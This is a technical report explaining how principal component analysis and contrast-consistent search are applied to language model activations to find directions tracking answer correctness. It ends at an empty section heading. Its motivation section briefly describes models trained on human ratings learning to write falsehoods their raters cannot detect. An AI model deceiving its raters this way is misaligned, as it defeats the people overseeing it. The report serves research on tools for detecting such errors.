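# Unsupervised analysis of language model activations for structure related to answer correctness

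## What the analysis does and what its results can mean

Unsupervised analysis of language model activations is a way to look for structure inside a language model without specifying in advance what to find. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers collect them for many outputs, some right and some wrong, and use a statistical method, most often principal component analysis (PCA), to find the few directions along which they vary most. They use correctness labels, which are outside judgements of whether each output is right or wrong, only after this step, to check whether any direction separates the right outputs from the wrong ones. Such a direction might flag errors on questions that nobody can mark. Researchers still need to explain the directions that match nothing in the labels.

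### Activations and principal components

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains how the model processes them, using the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a long series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector alone. It should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

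An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Four tokens in a six-layer model give 24 activations, so researchers studying an output have to choose a layer and a token position. Many studies use the last token because information flows only forwards through the text, so only the last position has access to all of it.

An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is 768 in some small models and many thousands in large ones. PCA is easiest to picture when d is two. Each output is then a dot on a sheet of paper, and a thousand outputs form a cloud. If the cloud is shaped like a slanted cigar, a line along its length captures most of the difference between dots. That line is the leading component, or PC1. The second component is perpendicular to the first and captures as much of the remaining spread as one line can. In higher dimensions, the procedure continues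 in the same way. A component's variance share is the fraction of the total variance that lies along it.

Software usually gets all of this from a singular value decomposition (SVD). The n activations are the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and each column has had its mean subtracted. The SVD writes X as a product UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The columns of V are the principal components, and the rows of UΣ are the points' coordinates along them. The variance along component i is σᵢ²/(n−1), so its variance share is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared entries. The principal components are also the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XᵀX/(n−1), but the SVD finds them without computing that matrix.

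PCA does not use correctness labels, so its first component will separate right from wrong outputs only if that difference happens to be the direction of greatest variance in the activations. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, found patterns in PCA plots that looked like a correct/incorrect separation. It then used labelled probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with correctness labels, because the directions of greatest variance need not match the variables that matter for the task.

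A strong, stable direction in a model's activations is evidence of some regularity, but that regularity may have little to do with correctness. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed two directions from the same fifty labelled science questions. The first runs from the question with no answer to the question with its correct answer, and the second runs from wrong answers to the correct one. In the model Gemma-2-2B, the first direction was far more consistent across questions (its average was 27 times its spread, against 10 for the second). But it was nearly useless for picking the right option, with 27.6% accuracy against 66.5% for the second, because it encoded the presence of an answer regardless of the answer's quality.

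PCA has been used on this problem since at least 2020, when Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva published *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*. They studied models that answer a question by marking a span of words in a passage, on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia text) and SubjQA (questions about reviews). For each question and passage, they ran PCA over the tokens' activations and kept the components that made up 95% of the variance, to remove noise. They then measured how similar the directions of the answer tokens' activations were, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the last of six layers, the average similarity was higher when the model had marked the right span, by 0.095 on the SQuAD test set and by 0.129 on SubjQA.

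The analysis used PCA only as a filter, and no single component represented correctness. How well the similarities predicted correctness varied between datasets. On SQuAD, they scored 49.19% on macro F1, which gives right and wrong predictions equal weight. Always guessing the more common class scored 45.65%, and a set of simple cues such as answer length and word overlap scored 87.23%. On SubjQA, the similarities beat the simple cues, 69.36% to 61.90%. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the similarities, using 700 labelled examples for SQuAD and 475 for SubjQA, although the abstract describes the method as needing no labelled data.

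*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't use labels in its search. It looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite, confident answers to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question.

### Three targets under one name

Papers in this field use "truth" and "correctness" for at least three different things. Burns and colleagues take questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?", attach the answers themselves, and study whether the resulting statement is true. The model did not write that statement and might never have written it. Even this kind of truth may not be uniform. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) treats the truth of facts and the correctness of computed results as separate cases, and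 finds that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and on whether the model is prompted to assess correctness.

A model's own mistakes are a harder test for a probe than a list of false statements, because the model assigned them enough probability to generate them. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained a probe to detect errors in generated answers, then used it to choose among 30 answers that the model had produced to the same question. This raised accuracy on every task examined, by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model mostly answered wrongly or gave inconsistent answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements that the models had not written, then applied them to the models' own answers. It suggests that such probes may detect what the model represents as true rather than what is true,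 which would help explain why they often generalise badly.

The last target is whether the model will answer a question correctly, predicted before it answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activation at the final token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the result. They computed a direction by taking the average activation for questions answered correctly and subtracting the average for the rest. They evaluated the direction's scores by AUROC, the probability that a random correct example scores higher than a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance). A direction computed from general trivia predicted success on questions about cities and birth years, beating the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities and 10 to 22 on birth years. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did little better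 than chance. Where models replied "I don't know", that reply correlated strongly with the score.

A signal found before the model has produced an answer can only reflect the question and how well the model handles similar questions, so "confidence" or "familiarity" seems a better name for it than "truth". *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which also predicts success before generation, therefore compares its probes with baselines that use only the prompt's words or word count.

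Results for one target do not necessarily hold for another, and they may not hold across tasks with the same target. Armstrong and colleagues found that their direction from science questions worked on related school subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. They also report that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular in two of three small models. The failed transfer is stronger evidence than the angles, because two unrelated directions in a space of over a thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and noise in an estimate from fifty examples also makes directions look closer to perpendicular.

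### Representing and believing

Even if a component separates true statements from false ones, this does not establish that the model represents truth, let alone that it believes the statements. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that models have internal states that represent the world, but points out that these states need not be beliefs. Imagining is also a representational state, and it is not judged by whether it is true.

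The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the readout is mostly right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence means that the readout stays consistent when a sentence is rephrased, negated or joined to another. Uniformity means that the same representation, decoded in the same way, works across subjects. Use means that the model draws on the representation when producing text. A match between a component and a set of labels is relevant only to accuracy. In earlier work, they tested a published probe that was over 80% accurate on a dataset of common facts with no negated sentences. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probe on other negated sentences.

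A model's judgement of its answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so it is hard to tell which of the two a direction tracks. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where they disagree. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each, and then stated in a separate turn whether they believed a given answer of theirs was correct. Using only the confident judgements, Lu compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction for correctness should rank the rejected right answers higher. Lu fitted a direction on correctness labels alone in one subject and applied it in the other. In all eight such tests, the direction ranked an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected right one more often than not, with a probability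 between 0.567 and 0.874.

These cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often the conflict arises in ordinary use. But they show that a direction found using correctness labels can transfer to a new subject and still track something closer to the model's opinion.

### Why work without labels

Burns and colleagues motivate the analysis by arguing that training leads models away from the truth in ways that human marking may not catch. A model that imitates human text learns common misconceptions, and a model that people reward for answers that look true can learn to write falsehoods its raters cannot detect. Human marking becomes less reliable as the subject gets harder. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) start from the same worry about tasks beyond human ability.

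Labels can also be wrong without any outward sign. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators labelled examples with perfect consistency, but were right on 60% of the test examples and 53.8% of the training examples. Comparing their labels would not have revealed the errors, and a probe trained on those labels would have learned the annotators' shared mistake.

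A labelled probe may also learn what people would say instead of what is true. Training needs settled, unambiguous claims. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that among such claims, "true" coincides with properties like "true and believed by most Westerners" or "true and easily verifiable online", so the labels would be the same for any of these properties. The properties differ on disputed questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. These are the questions where an independent reading would be worth having, but no labels exist for them.

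This problem remains without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "believed by most Westerners" is about as logically coherent as "true", so a search for coherence can find either. Labels also specify which property to look for. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task designed to be impossible for its method, in which the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method fails because, without labels, nothing directs it to that preference. An unlabelled search for correctness therefore assumes that correctness is already prominent in the activations.

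### Where labels come back in

Few studies that describe themselves as unsupervised use no labels. This report calls a method fully unsupervised if correctness labels are used only in the final evaluation and the result of that evaluation does not influence any earlier choice. There are five places to check for the use of labels.

| Decision | How labels enter | What can be done without them |
|---|---|---|
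| Choosing examples and building pairs | Burns and colleagues balanced the labels; Canavan and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution per question | Attach "Yes" and "No" to every question, and take the questions in whatever proportion they come |
| Layer and token position | Canavan and colleagues took the layer where CCS performed best on GSM8K | Fix both in advance; Burns and colleagues used the last token of the last layer by default |
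| Component | Keep whichever component best matches the labels | Always take PC1 |
| Sign (which end means "correct") | Keep the better of two accuracies or AUROCs, as both groups did | Use logical relations between statements, which Burns and colleagues sketch in an appendix |
| Evaluation | Score on a labelled test set | No direct substitute |

The choice of prompt wording can also depend on labels in a way that is easy to miss. In an experiment on small samples, Burns and colleagues used the prompt that produced the model's most accurate direct answers on each dataset, and identifying that prompt requires labels.

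Using correctness labels to fix a direction's sign takes only one bit of information, which a handful of reliable examples could supply. Using them to choose the layer and component is more serious, because the choice is made from many candidates. A model with 32 layers and 50 components per layer has 1,600 directions, and the one that best matches the labels will look better than chance even if none has anything to do with correctness.

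Balancing the examples may matter most for PCA. Suppose correct and incorrect examples are a distance g apart along some direction, and a fraction p of them are correct. The variance due to correctness is then p(1−p)g². With equal numbers that is 0.25g². With 99% correct it is 0.0099g², about a twenty-fifth as much, so a direction that would have ranked first can drop far down the ranking even though the model hasn't changed. Someone with no labels cannot balance the data, and real collections are often lopsided. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for malicious code, where most of the available examples will be harmless. One of their training sets contains no malicious examples at all, so p equals 1, the corresponding variance is zero, and PCA cannot detect the distinction.

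## Preparing the activations and computing their principal components

PCA treats every source of variance alike, so if the texts differ mainly in subject, PC1 will mostly follow subject. Most of the researcher's control over the result therefore comes before the PCA, in choosing the texts, token and layer, what to subtract from the activations, and whether to rescale them. These choices can affect whether correctness appears in PC1 or in a later component, and some produce a PC1 that explains a very large share of the variance but has little to do with the text's content.

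### Texts

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their datasets so that the statements would differ in few ways other than truth. They studied three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements that are plainly true or false. Every statement in a dataset follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", so the statements hardly differ in structure or subject. About half of them are true.

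Even when statements share a template, their truth can correlate with a particular word. China has many large cities, so many of the true city statements end in "China". If the false statements had used all countries equally often, a statement ending in "China" would usually have been true, and a direction representing "China" would have partly separated true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by choosing countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones.

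Marks and Tegmark limited the number statements to numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine because size dominated the top principal components when the statements included small numbers. The models represent the size of numbers on an uneven scale, with a much bigger gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty.

In the two larger models, true and false statements from these datasets separate in plots of the first two components. The first component of the city statements also separates true from false in several other datasets, including some uncurated ones that Marks and Tegmark took from earlier work. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers cluster by wording instead, for example by whether they contain "eighty". The directions that separate true from false often align across datasets. The most striking exceptions are the directions for statements and their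 negations.

This is good evidence that truth can be a prominent feature in a large enough model. It is much weaker evidence about how prominent truth is in ordinary text, because the curation removed competing sources of variation and relied on knowing which statements were true. The PCA evidence is also visual, and a plot that looks well separated is a weaker result than an AUROC on new statements.

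### Token and layer

Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to analyze by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored its activations. Then they reran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing a single activation with the corresponding one from the Toronto run, and measured how far the output moved towards TRUE.

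Replacing activations had an effect in three places: at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark reasoned that the activations at the end of the statement summarise it. They ran PCA on the deepest of these that had an effect when replaced, which in the 13-billion-parameter model is the activation at the full stop in layer 15. For the PCA, they left out the marked examples and the question, so nothing in the text prompted the model to judge truth.

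Another advantage of the full stop is that it is the same token in every statement. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether or not they were true. The same problem arises with the last token of free-form answers, and ending every answer with the same punctuation or phrase can reduce it. But the full stop isn't always a good summary point. In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching showed the effect there for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

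Averaging the activations over all tokens of an answer reduces the influence of any single word. It also includes tokens from before the model settled on its answer, and a few unusually long vectors can dominate the average. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that vectors are much longer at the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMa. In LLaMa, this happens even when the first token is an ordinary word instead of the usual start marker. They warn that a few such vectors can hide the structure among all the others.

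A researcher can also treat every token as a separate data point, but the principal components then also capture differences between kinds of token. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, did this with prompts containing five solved examples, such as words with their antonyms, and one unsolved example. Thirty components explained 40–90% of the variance in six models. In the three components that best fitted their account of the task, the tokens clustered by role (question word, separator or answer word). This clustering suited their purpose, but differences in token role are unwanted variation when looking for structure related to correctness.

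Published results mostly favour layers in the middle of the model or a little later. In Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements are not separated in the early layers. The separation emerges quickly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for statements joined by "and". Armstrong and colleagues got their best results at 56–70% of the model's depth in five models, but they tested nothing much shallower, so they could have missed an earlier peak. Burns and colleagues, using CCS, found that middle layers worked better than the last layer in two of their six models.

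All of these comparisons used labels or the model's TRUE/FALSE answers. A fully unsupervised study can still use their results by fixing one layer, say at 60% of depth, before looking at any data. It can also report every layer, which avoids choosing one but leaves the reader with many components to compare.

### The covariance matrix and its eigenvectors

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the chosen activations, each a column of d numbers, and let x̄ be their average. Subtracting x̄ from every activation is called centring. The covariance matrix is

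C = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

It has d rows and d columns, and the entry in row j and column k measures how coordinates j and k vary together. For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the data along v is vᵀCv. PC1 is the v that makes this as large as possible. Maximising vᵀCv while holding the length of v at 1 leads to the eigenvector equation

Cv = λv.

Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀCv = λ, so each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is PC1, the one with the next largest is PC2, and so on. Component i accounts for a share λᵢ/(λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the variance, and the score of an activation x on it is vᵢᵀ(x − x̄). The sign of each component is ambiguous because if v solves the equation, so does −v.

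Studies of language models often have fewer examples than dimensions. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, ran PCA on 2,560-dimensional activations from 85 prompts. After centring, n examples can vary along at most n−1 directions, so at most 84 components have any variance, and the data don't determine the other 2,476. The components are easy to compute in this case because an n-by-n matrix is enough. If the rows of X are the centred activations, XXᵀ/(n−1) has the same nonzero eigenvalues as C. Multiplying an eigenvector for one of these eigenvalues by Xᵀ gives the matching principal component, up to length.

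The bigger difficulty is that, with few examples, noise can look like structure. For pure noise with equal variance in every direction, PC1's share of the variance is about (1/√n + 1/√d)². With 50 examples and 4,096 dimensions, that is 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the true share of 1/4,096 for any direction. A simple check is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the examples and run PCA again. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's variance but breaks its correlations with the others. A component is worth interpreting only if its share is clearly larger than what PCA finds in the shuffled data.

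### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first is +4 for history questions and −4 for chemistry questions. The second is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Both topics and both outcomes are equally common, and topic is independent of correctness. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.25.

The topic axis has variance 16 + 0.25 = 16.25, where the 16 comes from a value that is +4 half the time and −4 the other half, and the 0.25 comes from noise. The correctness axis has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The two coordinates vary independently, so the covariance matrix is diagonal and its eigenvectors are the two axes. PC1 is topic, which has 16.25/17.5 or about 93% of the variance and predicts correctness no better than chance. PC2 is correctness, with the remaining 7%. If the noise is normally distributed, splitting PC2 at zero classifies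 about 98% of the answers correctly, and its AUROC is above 0.99. Keeping only PC1, or dismissing small components as noise, would discard this signal.

We now take one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and subtract one activation from the other, choosing the order by coin toss. Both answers have the same topic, so the difference has only noise on the topic axis. The noise from the two answers adds up to a variance of 0.5 on each axis. On the correctness axis, the difference is +2 or −2 before noise, which gives a variance of 4, or 4.5 with noise. PC1 is now the correctness axis, and it accounts for 4.5/5, or 90%, of the variance.

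The coin toss is essential. If every difference were the correct answer minus the incorrect one, the correctness coordinate would always be +2 apart from noise. Its average would also be +2, and centring would subtract it. Only noise of equal size on both axes would remain, so PC1 would point in an arbitrary direction.

| Data | Variance on topic axis | Variance on correctness axis | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
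| Single answers | 16.25 | 1.25 | Topic, 93% |
| Differences in random order | 0.5 | 4.5 | Correctness, 90% |
| Correct minus incorrect every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | Arbitrary, about 50% |

In the last row, the average difference is a good estimate of the correctness direction. But it requires labels, because putting the correct answer first every time requires knowing which answer is correct. If the first answer is instead the model's preferred one and is right 90% of the time, the variance on the correctness axis still falls to 1.94 and PC1's share to about 80%. Choosing the order at random fixes this without labels.

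The example favors PCA because it makes topic and correctness perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, whereas the features in a network often overlap. If the correctness direction for single answers were at 45° to the topic axis, PC1 would still lie almost exactly along the topic axis. PC2 would have to be perpendicular to PC1, which would put it about 47° from the correctness direction, and its accuracy would drop from 98% to 91%. A component can therefore predict correctness well and still be a poor estimate of the direction in which the model represents it.

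### What to subtract

Subtraction is useful only if the two texts share everything except the property of interest. The two directions that Armstrong and colleagues computed from science questions show what happens when they don't. Write h(Q, A) for the activation at the last token of a question Q followed by an answer A, scaled to length 1, and A⁺ for the correct answer. The direction that was consistent but nearly useless for picking answers averages

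h(Q, A⁺) − h(Q, no answer)

over the questions, and the other averages

h(Q, A⁺) − the mean of h(Q, w) over the wrong answers w.

Adding an answer changes the activations by roughly a + c, where a is the shift that any answer causes and c depends on whether the answer is right. Subtracting the question alone leaves a + c, which is mostly a. Subtracting the wrong answers cancels a and leaves only the difference between right and wrong. Armstrong and colleagues call the direction from the first subtraction "answer-ness". It did as badly in two other small models as in Gemma-2-2B. On four-option science questions, it picked the right option 26.1% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 35.1% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability scored 35.0% and 41.0%, and the direction computed against wrong answers scored 44.7% and 61.1%.

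The split is less clean at layer 12 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B, where the two directions are nearly identical (cosine similarity of about 0.99) and the answer-minus-question direction does slightly better (58.0% against 53.2%). Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of that layer and don't explain why it occurs.

Centring the answer-minus-question vectors for PCA would remove the average shift associated with being an answer. The principal components would then capture how answers differ from one another, such as in wording and length. If every answer in the set is correct, centring also removes any constant effect of correctness. In a mix of correct and incorrect answers, variation related to correctness remains, but the leading components may reflect other differences instead.

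Some researchers do not centre the activations. Ning and colleagues, for example, skip this step to keep the origin in place in their plots. PCA then decomposes approximately C + x̄x̄ᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix and x̄ is the mean activation, and when x̄ is large, PC1 points roughly along it. Uncentred PCA on answer-minus-question vectors would probably return a PC1 that reflects how answers differ from questions in general, and the large share of variation it explains could be mistaken for a discovery.

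Subtracting a single average from all the activations is sometimes not enough. Burns and colleagues compare a "Yes" and a "No" version of each question, and the most obvious difference between the two sets is the final word. They subtract each set's own average from its activations, so that the two sets no longer form separate clusters. This has the same effect on the "Yes" minus "No" differences as centring them directly. It doesn't remove the truth signal, because the right answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others.

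### Vector length and very large dimensions

Lee's study shows that a strong PC1 can be an artefact of the length of the activation vectors. Lee asked Gemma 3 4B to classify statements such as "This sentence is false", along with coherent controls, as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Lee recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and ran PCA at four layers. At layer 12, PC1 held 92.2% of the variance and correlated with vector length at r = 0.99995. After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, PC1's share fell to 26.1%.

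The 92.2% reflected the lengths of the vectors and had almost nothing to do with the four categories. Yet the same layer did contain relevant information, since a probe trained on labels there separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The first two components' combined share of the variance also depended heavily on the layer. It rose from 59.5% in layer 0 to a peak of 94.3% in layer 12, then fell to 74.4% by layer 18 and 52.4% by layer 33. The model's right and wrong classifications overlapped in the plots.

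Length can vary this much because the model's later layers hardly depend on it. In most current models, each layer computes

new activation = old activation + F(Norm(old activation)),

where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before the layer's main computation F. If an activation doubles in length without changing direction, F receives essentially the same input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes magnitude as "close to free in the forward direction" for this reason. Length still affects how much each later addition can turn the vector, so it isn't meaningless, but a large difference in length need not reflect a large difference in content.

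Activation vectors get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports average lengths rising from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. It names the model as LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, so at least one of the model name and the layer numbers must be wrong. It also reports exponential growth in the other models it examined. PCA on activations pooled from all layers would therefore mostly describe the last few layers. *PRISM* (2026), a study of reasoning steps, avoids this by centring each layer's activations separately and dividing them by a single number, their root-mean-square size, before pooling.

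Often the extra length comes from one or two coordinates with very large values, called massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the standard definition, which requires the largest value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and on particular tokens, and their values hardly depend on the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds them in coordinates 2100 and 4743 at the first word of the text in LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B they are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and they appear at the first full stop or line break, among other places. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to a single input coordinate of one small network inside the model. When that coordinate rises above a threshold (or,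 in some models, falls below one), the network's output contains the massive activation.

The spike dominates PCA on pooled tokens because only a minority of tokens have it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran ten models on Wikipedia text and found that PC1 explained 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Leaving out the first token of each text cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so this fix doesn't work for every model.

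When PC1 accounts for this much of the variance, a reconstruction can capture nearly all of the total variance and still miss much of the rest of the activation. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rebuilt activations captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

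*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder problem. The largest single coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. The two results are hard to compare directly because a principal component can combine several coordinates and the studies sampled different models and tokens. Researchers should measure this share in the model they are using instead of assuming either figure.

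Recording one fixed token from each text removes much of the problem. If that token has the same spike every time, centring subtracts the spike along with the rest of the average. The problem remains if the token has the spike in only some texts. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the full stop at the end of a short statement is usually the first one in the text, but a statement about St. Louis contains an earlier one. The final full stop could then lack the spike, and PC1 might separate statements with abbreviations from the others.

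### Whether to rescale

Several forms of rescaling are in use, and they have very different effects.

| Operation | Effect on PCA |
|---|---|
| Divide all activations by one number | None: the directions and shares stay the same |
| Divide each activation by its own length | Removes differences in length; shrinks the content of long vectors most |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Stops a few coordinates from dominating; magnifies coordinates that barely vary |
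| Limit the largest coordinates to three standard deviations from their mean | Reduces extreme values and leaves other coordinates alone |
| Remove PC1 from every activation | Leaves the other components as they were and raises their shares |
| Whiten, so that every direction has variance 1 | Leaves nothing to rank, so PC1 is undefined |

Burns and colleagues divide the vectors in each of their two sets by a single number based on that set's average vector length. Because the two sets are so similar, this should barely affect the principal components. That fits their comment that the step matters less than subtracting the averages.

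Scaling each activation to length 1 is the usual fix for the problem in Lee's data. But if one huge coordinate accounts for most of a vector's length, scaling shrinks the other coordinates to almost nothing, and by different amounts in different texts. Scaling also discards the vector's length, which might be related to correctness in some models. It is safer to run PCA with and without scaling, and to correlate PC1 with vector length and with the largest coordinates before interpreting it any other way.

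Burns and colleagues object more fundamentally that variance is not intrinsic to how a network behaves. A network can stretch one direction of its activations and compensate in later layers without changing its outputs. In the worked example with single answers, stretching the correctness axis by a factor of five would raise its variance from 1.25 to 31.25. Correctness would become PC1, with 66% of the variance, although the network would give the same answers. Dividing each axis by its standard deviation would instead give topic and correctness equal variance. A component's share of the variance therefore depends on the texts, the layer and the scaling, and a component with 90% of the variance may matter less to the model's output than one with 1%.

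## Finding a truth direction from contrast pairs

In the worked example, subtracting one answer's activation from another's cancelled the topic and moved correctness from PC2 to PC1. This required one correct and one incorrect answer to every question. Burns and colleagues build such pairs without knowing which answer is correct, by attaching both "Yes" and "No" to each yes–no question so that one of the two texts must be true.

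### From questions to a direction

The simplest version of their method is CRC-TPC, which stands for contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component. It has five steps.

1. Write two texts for each question qᵢ. The text xᵢ⁺ ends in "Yes" and xᵢ⁻ ends in "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the last token's activations, φ(xᵢ⁺) and φ(xᵢ⁻).
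3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Call the results φ̃(xᵢ⁺) and φ̃(xᵢ⁻).
4. Form the difference vectors dᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻), run PCA on them and keep PC1, written v.
5. Compute the score vᵀdᵢ for each question. Questions with positive scores form one group and questions with negative scores form the other.

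If the method works, the answer is "Yes" for one group and "No" for the other. Any two mutually exclusive answers can replace "Yes" and "No". For product reviews, Burns and colleagues used "positive" and "negative".

Because of the sign ambiguity, PCA doesn't determine which group is true and which is false. Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine this, in principle, without labels. If the method puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. Provided the model handles "and" and "or" correctly, the group containing the "or" statement is the true one, and the group containing the "and" statement is the false one.

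A simple model shows why the group averages in step 3 have to go. Let qᵢ also stand for the part of the activation that both texts share, and let w_yes and w_no be the effects of the final word. Let t be the truth direction, and let sᵢ be +1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if it is wrong. Then

φ(xᵢ⁺) ≈ qᵢ + w_yes + sᵢt

φ(xᵢ⁻) ≈ qᵢ + w_no − sᵢt,

and the difference between them is (w_yes − w_no) + 2sᵢt. The part in brackets is the same for every question and says nothing about the answer, but it may be much longer than t. If half the answers are "Yes", the sᵢ average to zero, so subtracting the group averages removes the bracket and leaves 2sᵢt.

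Standard PCA centres the difference vectors anyway, so skipping step 3 would not change v. It would still change the classification, because the bracket would shift every score by the same amount, which could put all the questions on the same side of zero.

Step 3 works less well when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", the sᵢ average 0.8, and the subtraction also removes 1.6t. With t of length 1, "Yes" questions then score 0.4 and "No" questions score −3.6. Zero still lies between the groups, but modest noise would push many "Yes" questions across it. The subtraction removes only what is constant across questions, so if the word "Yes" affects the activation differently in different questions, that variation stays in the difference vectors.

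### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from the same pairs and the same subtraction, but trains a small classifier instead of running PCA. The classifier gives each text a probability of being true,

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b),

where θ is the direction, b is an offset and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the average over all questions of

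[p(xᵢ⁺) + p(xᵢ⁻) − 1]² + min{p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)}².

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The other term is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Both terms are needed because a classifier could make the consistency loss zero by giving every text 0.5, or the confidence loss zero by giving every text 0. The total loss would be 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. It is zero only if one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

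A classifier that only detects the word "Yes" would also meet this condition, because it would give 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. Its loss would be perfect even though it had no information about any answer. Subtracting the group averages rules out this solution, so CCS depends on this subtraction even more than PCA does.

To answer a question, CCS averages p(xᵢ⁺) and 1 − p(xᵢ⁻) and chooses "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. This happens exactly when p(xᵢ⁺) is larger than p(xᵢ⁻) and, since σ is increasing and b is the same for both texts, exactly when θᵀdᵢ is positive. CCS and CRC-TPC therefore classify by the same rule and differ only in the direction they use.

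The CCS loss has no closed-form solution. Burns and colleagues minimised it from ten random starting directions and kept the run with the lowest loss, which they could do without labels.

### What the methods achieved

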